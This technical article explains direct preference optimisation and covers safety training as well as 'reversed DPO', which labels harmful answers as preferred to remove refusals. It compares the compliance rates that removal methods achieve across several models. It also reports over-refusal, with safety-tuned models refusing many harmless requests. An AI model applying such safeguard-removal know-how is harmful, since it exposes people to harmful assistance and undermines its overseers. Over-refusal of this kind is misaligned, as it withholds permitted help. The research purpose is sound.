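# Direct preference optimisation and the loss of safety behaviour in language models

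## What is direct preference optimisation, and how does it make models safer?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Training widens the gap in log-probability between the two answers, measured against a frozen copy of the model called the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method and notes that OpenAI's fine-tuning service supports it for the GPT-4.1 models. Developers use DPO to train models in prose style, mathematical reasoning and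 refusing harmful requests, among other things.

### Pretraining, imitation and refusal

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. We write π(y | x) for the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer y after a prompt x. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, usually a sizeable negative number for an answer of more than a few words. After pretraining, a model will continue almost anything. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, compared checkpoints from several model families and found almost no refusals among the pretrained ones.

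Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer supplies prompts with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce those answers token by token. If some prompts are harmful requests paired with refusals, which are answers that decline to help, the model learns to refuse such requests. Safety fine-tuning is any training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. *How I Aligned Your Model* attributes most of a model's safety to instruction tuning, and found that it also made models refuse more harmless requests.

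Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, which show it what to write but not what to avoid. Demonstrations are also expensive, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than an expert can write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two stages after SFT. In the first, people rank answers from the SFT model, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the second, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

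The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs another network to estimate expected scores, and it needs new answers throughout training. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, quotes 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for one SFT run against 60 for PPO, and warns that these figures leave out some of the computation used in post-training. DPO still uses the human comparisons but needs no reward model or reinforcement learning.

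### From human choices to a loss

The derivation starts with a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one (w for winner, l for loser):

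P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, which matters later.

RLHF takes this reward and looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

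where π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over answers that π itself generates, of log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of parting. Without such a price, the model could drift to strange text on which the reward model's scores are worthless, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

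This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − r(x, y)/β

and the reward can move inside the logarithm, which leaves the average of log[ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]. The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the repaired distribution, minus log Z(x), a quantity that does not depend on π at all. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best possible model is

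π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimum is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. A smaller β makes the scaling stronger. A one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Nobody can use that formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give. The contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

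r(x, y) = β log[ π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model looks only at the difference, so it cancels. Putting the trained model π_θ in place of the optimum, and asking for the parameters θ that make the recorded human choices most probable, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

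L = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The expression inside σ, called the margin, is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected answer, all multiplied by β. Calculating it requires four log-probabilities per pair, two from the model in training and two from the frozen copy. The language model serves as its own reward model, hence the original paper's subtitle. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form of reward loses no generality, since it can express every set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can. The equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, however, and a real network trained on a limited set of pairs may stop well short of it.

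### What a training step does

Writing m for the margin, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

Each training step moves against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(−m) sets the strength of the push. It equals the probability, under the model's current implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is better. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin m is zero and the factor is one half. As the margin grows, the factor shrinks towards zero because the model already ranks the pair correctly. If the margin becomes negative, the factor rises towards one.

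The shrinking matters because a log-probability has no lower limit, so a method that kept pushing the rejected answer down at full strength would never finish. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a method, called unlikelihood training, on summaries of forum posts, and the model produced a few words repeated over and over.

In an example with β = 0.1, the prompt is a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal, and the rejected answer is harmful.

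| Answer | Log-probability under the reference model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (preferred) | −20 | −18 | +2 |
| Harmful answer (rejected) | −25 | −35 | −10 |

The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−10)) = 1.2. The loss has fallen from −log σ(0) = 0.693 to −log σ(1.2) = 0.263, and the weight on further updates has fallen from 0.50 to 0.23. At a margin of 3, this weight would be below 0.05.

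Before training, the refusal was already about 150 times (e to the power of 5) as probable as the harmful answer, but the loss still started at 0.693, as it would have if the harmful answer had been more probable. This is because the loss measures only change from the reference model, whichever answer that model already favoured. The loss also depends only on the total change. Ten of the twelve units of change came from the harmful answer becoming less probable, but any other split of the twelve would give the same loss, even one in which the refusal became less probable than it was before training. A later section covers this effect, called likelihood displacement.

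With a larger β, the model needs to move less to reach a given margin. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.5, a total shift of 2.4 units would have produced the same margin as the 12-unit shift described above. The weight then shrinks sooner, and the model tends to stay closer to its starting point.

The formula has no term for harm or quality. Which answer becomes more likely depends only on the label, so swapping the labels in the example would train the model towards the harmful answer. The original experiments barely tested safety. They covered film-review sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In summarisation, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best. The dialogue data included human judgements of harmlessness,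 but these were mixed with judgements of helpfulness, and nobody scored refusals separately.

### SafeDPO: putting safety into the labels

That mixture is a problem. If annotators mark the more helpful of two answers, a fluent harmful answer can beat a refusal, and DPO will then train the model towards it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, a paper from the ICLR machine learning conference, correct the pairs before training begins. Every answer in their data carries a second label, safe or unsafe, and a simple rule combines the two:

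- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the two change places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair goes.

The justification reuses the derivation above. Suppose every unsafe answer has a reward of minus infinity. Then exp(r/β) is zero for those answers, so the optimal model never gives them and divides its probability among the safe ones according to their helpfulness. A safe answer always beats an unsafe one under this reward, which is the reason for the swap. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe answers at least some minimum probability for every prompt. This is a mild assumption because a refusal is nearly always possible. As with DPO itself, the guarantee applies only to the optimal model, so a trained network may still produce unsafe answers.

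SafeDPO adds one new setting, a safety margin Δ that the loss subtracts from the ordinary margin whenever a pair contains a safe answer and an unsafe one. In the worked example, Δ = 2 would turn the margin of 1.2 into −0.8 and raise the weight on further updates from 0.23 to 0.69, so the pair would keep influencing the model for longer. Δ does not change the theoretical optimum, which already puts an infinite margin between the two answers. Kim and colleagues found that safety was high at every value they tried from 0 (no safety margin) to 20, but the model became less helpful at 50.

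The main test of SafeDPO used Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, which was first fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset with about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test entries. This fine-tuned model was the common reference model for SafeDPO, several versions of ordinary DPO, and SafeRLHF, a reinforcement learning method with a separate model of harm. The test also included existing models trained on the same data with two other methods, SACPO and P-SACPO. Each model answered every test prompt once. An automatic scorer rated about 97% of SafeDPO's answers safe, and GPT-4 rated all of them safe. When SafeDPO was applied to starting models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the scorer rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of answers safe.

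Five human annotators labelled answers to 100 of the test questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety, SafeRLHF 0.932 and the SFT model only 0.43. The order reversed for helpfulness, with the SFT model scoring 0.868 and SafeDPO 0.499. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a refusal of a harmful question is not meant to help. GPT-4, however, had rated SafeDPO the most helpful, and Kim and colleagues suspect that an answer's safety affects how automatic judges score its helpfulness. That seems right, and it is a reason to read single scores from model judges with some care.

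The same paper used XSTest to measure how often the models refused harmless requests. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, some of which only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

| Training method | Safe prompts refused, wholly or partly (%) | Safe answers to unsafe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0 | 14.5 |
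| DPO, only pairs whose preferred answer is safe | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 4 | 81.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| P-SACPO | 1.2 | 84.5 |
| SACPO | 2.4 | 86 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

The gap between 14.5% and 81.5% came from the labels alone, since the loss, dataset and starting model were the same. Deleting the pairs in which an unsafe answer had won raised the figure only to 26.5%, so the model evidently needs examples in which training makes an unsafe answer less likely. SafeDPO got a perfect score, but in doing so it failed on about 31 of the 250 harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on one dataset and tested no models above 13 billion parameters.

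### DPO in current models

*WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual post-training techniques. Several developers' reports fit that description but differ in where they place DPO and what they use it for. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes SFT followed by DPO for the ordinary assistant models, and SFT, reinforcement learning and then DPO for the reasoning models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes five stages. DPO is the fourth, after reinforcement learning and before a final stage that trains the model on a written charter. In *Olmo 3* (2025), DPO serves mainly to improve reasoning. Each training pair contains a decent answer and a clearly worse one, and safety prompts make up a small part of the mix.

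Mistral uses an online version of DPO. The current model writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them, so the comparisons stay current as the model changes, unlike a fixed set of pairs. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach. Online DPO brings back the reward model and answer generation that DPO had made unnecessary, but it still avoids PPO. Both reports describe giving less weight to less certain rankings.

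When developers use DPO explicitly to improve safety, most of the effort goes into building the preference pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose developers added only one data source specifically for DPO, a collection of safety-related instructions. The SFT model wrote four answers to each prompt, another language model graded the answers in this collection for safety from 1 to 5, and the best and worst answers formed the pair. The team discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not learn to prefer a certain length.

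The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares preferred refusals written by people with ones written by the SFT model itself. The model was unlikely to produce the human-written refusals, and training towards them made it refuse too much and forget other skills. The refusals it wrote when suitably instructed taught it to refuse unsafe requests without those side effects. Harmless prompts matter as much as harmful ones, because pairs with harmless prompts can teach the model to prefer a useful answer to a needless refusal. They made up 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs that *How I Aligned Your Model* built for an Apertus model.

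DPO made Apertus 1.5 less likely to leak private information, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. In the privacy tests in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), the DPO stage cut leaks in response to direct requests from 32% to 4%. The paper also cites the developers' own figures for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of these after SFT and 81.5% after alignment, while the 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the rise came during DPO.

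DPO can also fail to teach a model to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to do so with a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. In one, the pairs set a good refusal against the model's own harmful answer, and the training figures were close to perfect, but the model then refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and a strong existing tendency to comply. Good training figures are compatible with this failure because the margin measures change from the starting model. If a refusal starts 40 units of log-probability behind a harmful answer, a shift of 12 units produces the same margin of 1.2 and loss of 0.263 as in the worked example, but the refusal is still 28 units behind and the model still complies.

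## What changes when the harmful answer is labelled as preferred?

Swapping the two labels in a preference pair reverses the direction of training and changes nothing else in the loss. Let s be a safe answer, such as a refusal, and h a harmful one. Ordinary safety training uses the margin

m = β log[ π_θ(s | x) / π_ref(s | x) ] − β log[ π_θ(h | x) / π_ref(h | x) ]

and the loss −log σ(m). Reversed DPO labels the harmful answer preferred and the safe answer rejected, so the two terms trade places. The margin becomes −m and the loss becomes −log σ(−m). The prompt, both answers, β and the reference model stay as they were.

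Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat DPO as a yes-or-no prediction problem. Each pair has a label A, which is +1 if people preferred the first answer and −1 if they preferred the second. The loss is −log σ(A · f), where f is the margin of the first answer over the second, so reversing the preference means multiplying A by −1. SafeDPO, described above, also reverses preferences, but does so to make the safe answer the preferred one.

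### The worked example with its labels swapped

The gradients of the two losses are

safety training: −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π_θ(s | x) − ∇ log π_θ(h | x) ]

reversed DPO: +β · σ(m) · [ ∇ log π_θ(s | x) − ∇ log π_θ(h | x) ]

At the start of training, m is zero and the weights σ(m) and σ(−m) both equal one half, so the gradients are exact opposites. When m moves away from zero, the gradients still point in opposite directions but differ in size, because the weights always add up to one and so one grows as the other shrinks.

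In the earlier example, with β = 0.1, safety training shifted the log-probability difference between the two answers by 12 units, for a margin of 1.2. Swapping the labels at that point gives a margin of −1.2 and a loss of 1.463. The weight on further updates rises from 0.23 to 0.77, so training initially pushes the model towards the harmful answer more than three times as strongly as it was pushing the model away from it before the swap.

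That calculation keeps the original model as the reference. However, training normally starts from the reference model, as in the setup Rafailov and colleagues describe. Someone applying reversed DPO to a finished, safety-trained model would therefore use that model as the new reference, which changes the starting figures.

| | Original model as reference | Safe model as reference |
|---|---|---|
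| Refusal, log-probability under the reference | −20 | −18 |
| Harmful answer, log-probability under the reference | −25 | −35 |
| Margin with swapped labels | −1.2 | 0 |
| Loss | 1.463 | 0.693 |
| Weight on further updates | 0.77 | 0.50 |

With the safe model as the reference, the loss starts at 0.693 again, even though the refusal's log-probability is now 17 units higher than the harmful answer's, making the refusal about 24 million times as probable.

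The gap between the refusal and the harmful answer still matters for behaviour. Once reversed DPO has undone the 12 units of safety training, the refusal is still 5 units ahead, as it was before that training, even though a margin of 1.2 and a loss of 0.263 look like success. The harmful answer draws level only after a shift of 17 units, when the margin is 1.7 and the loss is 0.168.

### Reversal in the ideal case

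The closed-form solution behind DPO shows where reversed training would end if everything worked perfectly. Let π₀ be the model before safety training. The best possible safety-trained model, for a reward r, is

π_safe(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Now suppose that the second round of labels expresses exactly the opposite preferences. If annotators in the first round chose one answer over another 60% of the time, those in the second choose it 40% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is the same as replacing r with −r, since reversing every preference reverses the sign of every difference in reward. With π_safe as the reference and the same β, the best possible model is

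π_rev(y | x) = π_safe(y | x) · exp( −r(x, y)/β ) / Z′(x) = π₀(y | x) / ( Z(x) · Z′(x) )

The two exponentials cancel. Both π_rev and π₀ must sum to one over all answers, so Z(x) · Z′(x) = 1 and π_rev = π₀, which means that ideal reversed training returns exactly the original model.

The harmful answers therefore come back in their old proportions and are no better written than before. The exponential factor can rescale an answer's probability but cannot raise it from zero, so in this account reversed DPO recovers abilities that the model already had. The result would be different if the second round used π₀ as its reference instead of π_safe. The optimum would then be proportional to π₀ · exp(−r/β), a model less likely to refuse than the original.

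Suppose every answer is either a refusal or a harmful answer, all answers of one kind have the same reward, and the original model refuses half the time. Training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the reward for refusals minus the reward for harmful answers. A gap of 4β raises the odds from 1 to about 55.

| Stage | Odds of refusal | Probability of refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
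| Original model | 1 | 50 |
| After safety training with a gap of 4β | 54.6 | 98.2 |
| Then reversed, gap of 2β | 7.4 | 88.1 |
| Then reversed, gap of 4β | 1 | 50 |
| Then reversed, gap of 8β | 0.018 | 1.8 |

Each of the last three rows starts from the safety-trained model. A weaker reversal leaves much of the refusal in place, an equal one restores the original model, and a stronger one makes the model refuse less than the original did. Nothing in the objective stops the change at 50%.

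The size of the gap depends on how consistently the labels favour one answer. Wills and colleagues give the margin that minimises the loss as log[ η / (1 − η) ], where η is the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. With β = 0.1, a gap of 4β is 0.4, which corresponds to labels that favour the refusal 60% of the time, and a gap of 8β corresponds to 69%. Labels in a safety dataset are usually far more consistent than that, which is one reason the ideal case is a poor guide to real training.

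### Where real training departs from the ideal

The closed-form solution assumes a model that can represent any distribution over answers. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then converges to the nearest reward the network can express. Which reward is nearest depends on the data, because the most frequent comparisons count the most.

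They illustrate the danger with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 each answer has a probability of one third. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. The first usually wins, so training raises θ, which also makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. At θ = 0.5 its probability has fallen from 33% to 19%, and the average reward from 2 to 1.88. This happens even with unlimited data and honest labels.

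Training on swapped labels need not retrace such a path. If most comparisons in the second round are between the first and second answers, the swapped labels mostly favour the first, and θ rises again instead of returning to zero. The example is small and deliberately awkward, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does in language models. But a reversed dataset is unlikely to contain the same prompts and answers as the developer's original safety data, so the two exponentials are unlikely to cancel exactly in practice.

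Reversed DPO can also leave a model that still refuses. The formula applies to every prompt, but a dataset covers only a few thousand, and fitting the dataset doesn't guarantee a change in what the model writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes a failed attempt to teach refusals in which the model's answers did not change even on four of the prompts used in training. Reversed DPO has the same form of loss, so it can fail in the same way.

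Wills and colleagues define a measure, contextual preference accuracy, that helps to explain such failures. It is the share of comparisons in which training has raised the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, relative to the reference model. A model can score perfectly even if the rejected answer is still more probable, or if both answers have become less likely.

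*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the lost probability can go to answers outside the dataset. In reversed DPO, the rejected answer is one particular refusal, so training could shift probability from it to a differently worded refusal or to nonsense. The two-kinds calculation assumes this cannot happen.

### β as a limit on reversal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The DPO loss contains no separate penalty of this kind, so a large β may not preserve most of a model's safety behaviour under reversed training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that β scales the margin in DPO, and Liu and colleagues describe the KL constraint as only implicit, through the presence of the reference model.

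This implicit constraint fails when the labels never disagree. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a pair of answers where people always prefer the same one. The Bradley-Terry model can produce a preference probability of 100% only if the reward gap between the answers is infinite. The optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the preferred answer over the rejected one by exp(gap/β), which is then infinite for every β, so it never gives the rejected answer. In reversed DPO, the ideal model therefore never refuses the training prompts, however large β is and however strongly the safe model favoured refusal.

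The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.049 at a margin of 3 to 0.0025 at 6 and 0.00005 at 10, and it has no minimum at any finite margin. The weight σ(−margin) shrinks later updates but never changes their direction. In the worked example with the safe model as reference, a margin of 3 means a shift of 30 units, which takes the refusal from 17 units ahead of the harmful answer to 13 units behind it.

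Unanimous labels are common even where opinion is divided. If 80% of people prefer one answer but the developer collects only one judgement per pair, every label is unanimous. With three judgements per pair, all three still favour the majority's answer about half the time. Reversed DPO deliberately makes the labels unanimous by marking the harmful answer as preferred in every pair.

A separate reward model gives some protection against this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that, in practice, reward models fit such data imperfectly and produce finite scores, whose effect a KL penalty can limit. DPO has no reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. Stopping training early can replace it, and how far the model moves then depends on the amount of training as well as β.

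The same paper tests the argument on a toy problem with three answers and no language model. In the data, the first answer beats both others and the second beats the third. DPO ended up giving the first answer almost all the probability at every regularisation strength the researchers tried. They also found that the probability of an answer that never wins a comparison goes to zero, and in a reversed dataset the refusal is that answer.

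Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the open-ended loss with a target. If Δ is the unscaled shift, meaning the change in the preferred answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected one's, the IPO loss for a pair is proportional to

( Δ − 1/(2β) )²

The target is 5 units when β = 0.1 and 1 unit when β = 0.5. Beyond the target, the loss rises again and training pulls the model back. If two answers start out equally likely and the labels are unanimous, IPO with β = 0.5 gives the preferred answer a probability of 73%, while DPO gives it 100%. In the example with two kinds of answer, reversed IPO would lower refusal from 98.2% to only 95.3% with β = 0.5, but to 27% with β = 0.1, so β again determines how far the model moves. IPO's target offers little protection against deliberate misuse if the person removing the safety behaviour also chooses the loss.

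A fixed target can also limit how much safety a model learns. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained models from eight families on safety preferences. IPO kept needless refusals low and answers helpful, but made the models only slightly safer. DPO and SafeDPO improved safety much more, but caused more needless refusals and worse answers. Varying β on a Llama 3.1 model did not predictably control how far DPO or SafeDPO moved it from the reference. The researchers propose a rival method and ran the others at their published default settings, so their ranking of methods deserves some caution. The finding on β is more persuasive because the theory predicts it.

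Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that β also affects the speed of training. At the start, the slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −β/2, so a very small β produces very small updates. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model with general preference data, the KL divergence from the reference reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. At still smaller values of β, the model barely moved from the reference.

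Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that training effectively stops when the slope falls below some small threshold t. The shift at that point is

Δ = (1/β) · log( β/t − 1 )

for any β above 2t, and below that the model never leaves the reference. The formula peaks at a small β and declines afterwards, as the measured shifts did. The tests used plain gradient descent, and the adaptive optimisers that developers generally prefer partly hide the effect. For common values such as 0.1 and 0.5, which lie above the peak in these tests, a larger β still tends to mean a smaller shift in a run of limited length. It slows the reversal without setting a limit on it.

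The DPO loss is also a poor guide to how much safety behaviour a model has lost. It depends only on the product of β and Δ, so very different shifts can give the same value. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference model differed several-fold.

### Different standards of success

The two uses of DPO have the same loss function but different starting models and aims. The labels for safety training in the table below follow *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on how fragile such training is. In practice, the model itself often generates the rejected answer, as with the pairs in the *Index SLM Technical Report*.

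| | Safety training | Reversed DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | A refusal or other safe answer | A harmful answer |
| Rejected answer | A harmful answer | A refusal or other safe answer |
| Reference model | Usually the model after supervised fine-tuning | Usually the finished, safety-trained model |
| How widely the behaviour must hold | Across harmful requests of every kind and wording, without refusals of harmless ones | Across the harmful requests that the person retraining the model cares about |

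The symmetry does not hold in the last row. Cherednichenko and Klypa judged safety training on four sets of harmful requests, two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, and several tests of general helpfulness, and a method could fail on any of these. Someone who wants a model to help with one kind of harm needs it to comply only with those requests, and may not mind if it still refuses other harmful requests or becomes worse at unrelated tasks. Reversed DPO can therefore succeed with much narrower generalisation than safety training needs.

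When Cherednichenko and Klypa set β to 0.01, the quality of the DPO model's answers collapsed, and its harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests it answered, was no longer a useful measure of safety. A model that no longer refuses but writes nonsense is of little use, so a test of reversed DPO has to measure the quality of the answers as well as the number of refusals.

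## How well does reversed DPO remove safety, and can DPO restore it?

Reversed DPO has made some models answer most harmful requests, left others almost unchanged, and ruined at least one model's writing without making it much more compliant. All three outcomes appear in early experiments by Yi, Ye and colleagues (2024). In *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*, they compared reversed DPO with SFT on harmful answers by retraining the chat versions of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, two families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and train).

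The table gives the harmful compliance rate on a benchmark of 520 requests, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of 10.

| Model | Compliance before (%) | After SFT (%) | After reversed DPO (%) | MT-Bench before | After SFT | After reversed DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.77 | 97.88 | 0.77 | 6.70 | 6.33 | 6.41 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 1.92 | 74.42 | 9.42 | 6.97 | 6.83 | 1.77 |
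| Baichuan 2 Chat 7B | 3.65 | 71.73 | 80.38 | 5.76 | 5.51 | 4.91 |
| Baichuan 2 Chat 13B | 4.04 | 75.77 | 58.85 | 6.68 | 3.60 | 2.96 |

On the smaller Baichuan model, reversed DPO removed more safety than SFT did, but it removed none from the smaller Llama model. Even on a test whose requests overlapped with the training data, the Llama model's compliance fell from 4% to 0%.

The larger Llama model's low compliance rate is also misleading. On another set of 1,938 harmful questions, its compliance rate fell from 28.8% to 8.7%, but the automated judge counted irrelevant answers and empty promises of help as harmless. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge but lost the ability to hold a usable conversation. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.97 to 1.77, while its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 53.5 to 49.5.

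### Why Llama 2 resisted

Yi and colleagues tentatively attribute the resistance to β. The best value they found for the Llama models was larger than for the Baichuan models, and they suggest that this kept the Llama models closer to the reference. But they chose each model's β by searching over several values, including smaller ones for the Llama models, so the larger β may be a result of the resistance rather than its cause. β also can't be the only factor, because both Llama models ended up with the same value, yet one barely changed and the other broke.

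Their appendix offers other explanations, including perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Baichuan 2 Chat 7B had a much lower perplexity on the harmful answers than the other three models. In the worked example's terms, its harmful answers probably started fewer units behind its refusals, so a smaller shift was enough to bring them level. This fits the 80% figure well but does not explain why Baichuan 2 Chat 13B, whose perplexity was not similarly low, still reached 59%.

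The Llama models were harder to change in other ways too. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions and hand-written jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) both weakened the Baichuan models' refusals but hardly affected Llama's. But SFT on harmful answers succeeded on both families. Llama's general robustness and some weakness specific to DPO both seem to have contributed, and these experiments cannot show how much each did.

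### Adding imitation to preferences

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains a model to imitate the preferred answer, as in SFT, and to favour it over the rejected one, as in DPO. Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed it in *ORPO* (2024) for ordinary preference training. They had noticed that SFT on only the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset also made a small model more likely to produce the rejected answers, because both kinds of answer belong to the same sort of conversation.

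Their loss adds a preference term to the usual SFT loss:

L = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

L_OR = −log σ( log[ odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x) ] ), where odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

L_SFT is the average negative log-probability of the preferred answer's tokens. P is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so a long answer doesn't count as improbable merely for being long. λ sets the weight of the preference term. The loss uses no reference model, which halves the number of network passes in each training step. It therefore contains no record of how the model behaved before training.

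To see what the imitation term does, suppose the preferred answer has a typical token probability of 0.5, which training lowers to 0.4, and the rejected answer has one of 0.8, which training lowers to 0.2. Suppose also that the two answers are equally long and that λ is 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for their Mistral models.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of preferred answer | 1 | 0.67 |
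| Odds of rejected answer | 4 | 0.25 |
| Preference term, L_OR | 1.609 | 0.318 |
| Imitation term, L_SFT | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| Total ORPO loss | 0.854 | 0.948 |

The DPO loss would fall here because the rejected answer lost more probability than the preferred one. The ORPO loss would rise because the preferred answer also became less likely, although at λ = 1 the preference term would dominate and the ORPO loss would fall too. In practice, Hong and colleagues found that ORPO raised the probability of preferred answers about as much as SFT did, while lowering that of rejected answers.

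### Six methods on four newer models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, ran the broadest comparison of how well these objectives remove and restore safety behaviour. They tried six methods of removing it from the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GLM-4 9B and Gemma 2 9B, then tried to restore it in two of the models.

Four of the methods are forms of SFT that freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. LoRA is the standard kind of adapter. QLoRA uses it on a compressed copy of the model. AdaLoRA gives more of the adapter's capacity to the parts of the network that seem to need it, and IA3 only rescales some of the network's internal signals. The other two, DPO and ORPO, also use LoRA adapters. As a further check, the researchers ran SFT on all of each model's parameters.

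The test consisted of 1,900 harmful questions in ten categories. Three language models judged every answer: two versions of Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, and GPT-4o mini. These are the resulting harmful compliance rates, in per cent:

| Model | Before | LoRA | SFT on all parameters | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 35.1 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 41.5 | 75.8 |
| Mistral | 53.1 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 59.6 | 77.4 |
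| GLM-4 | 24.8 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 42.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 51.3 | 22.6 | 79.6 |
| Average | 28.8 | 59.0 | 71.1 | 41.6 | 75.4 |

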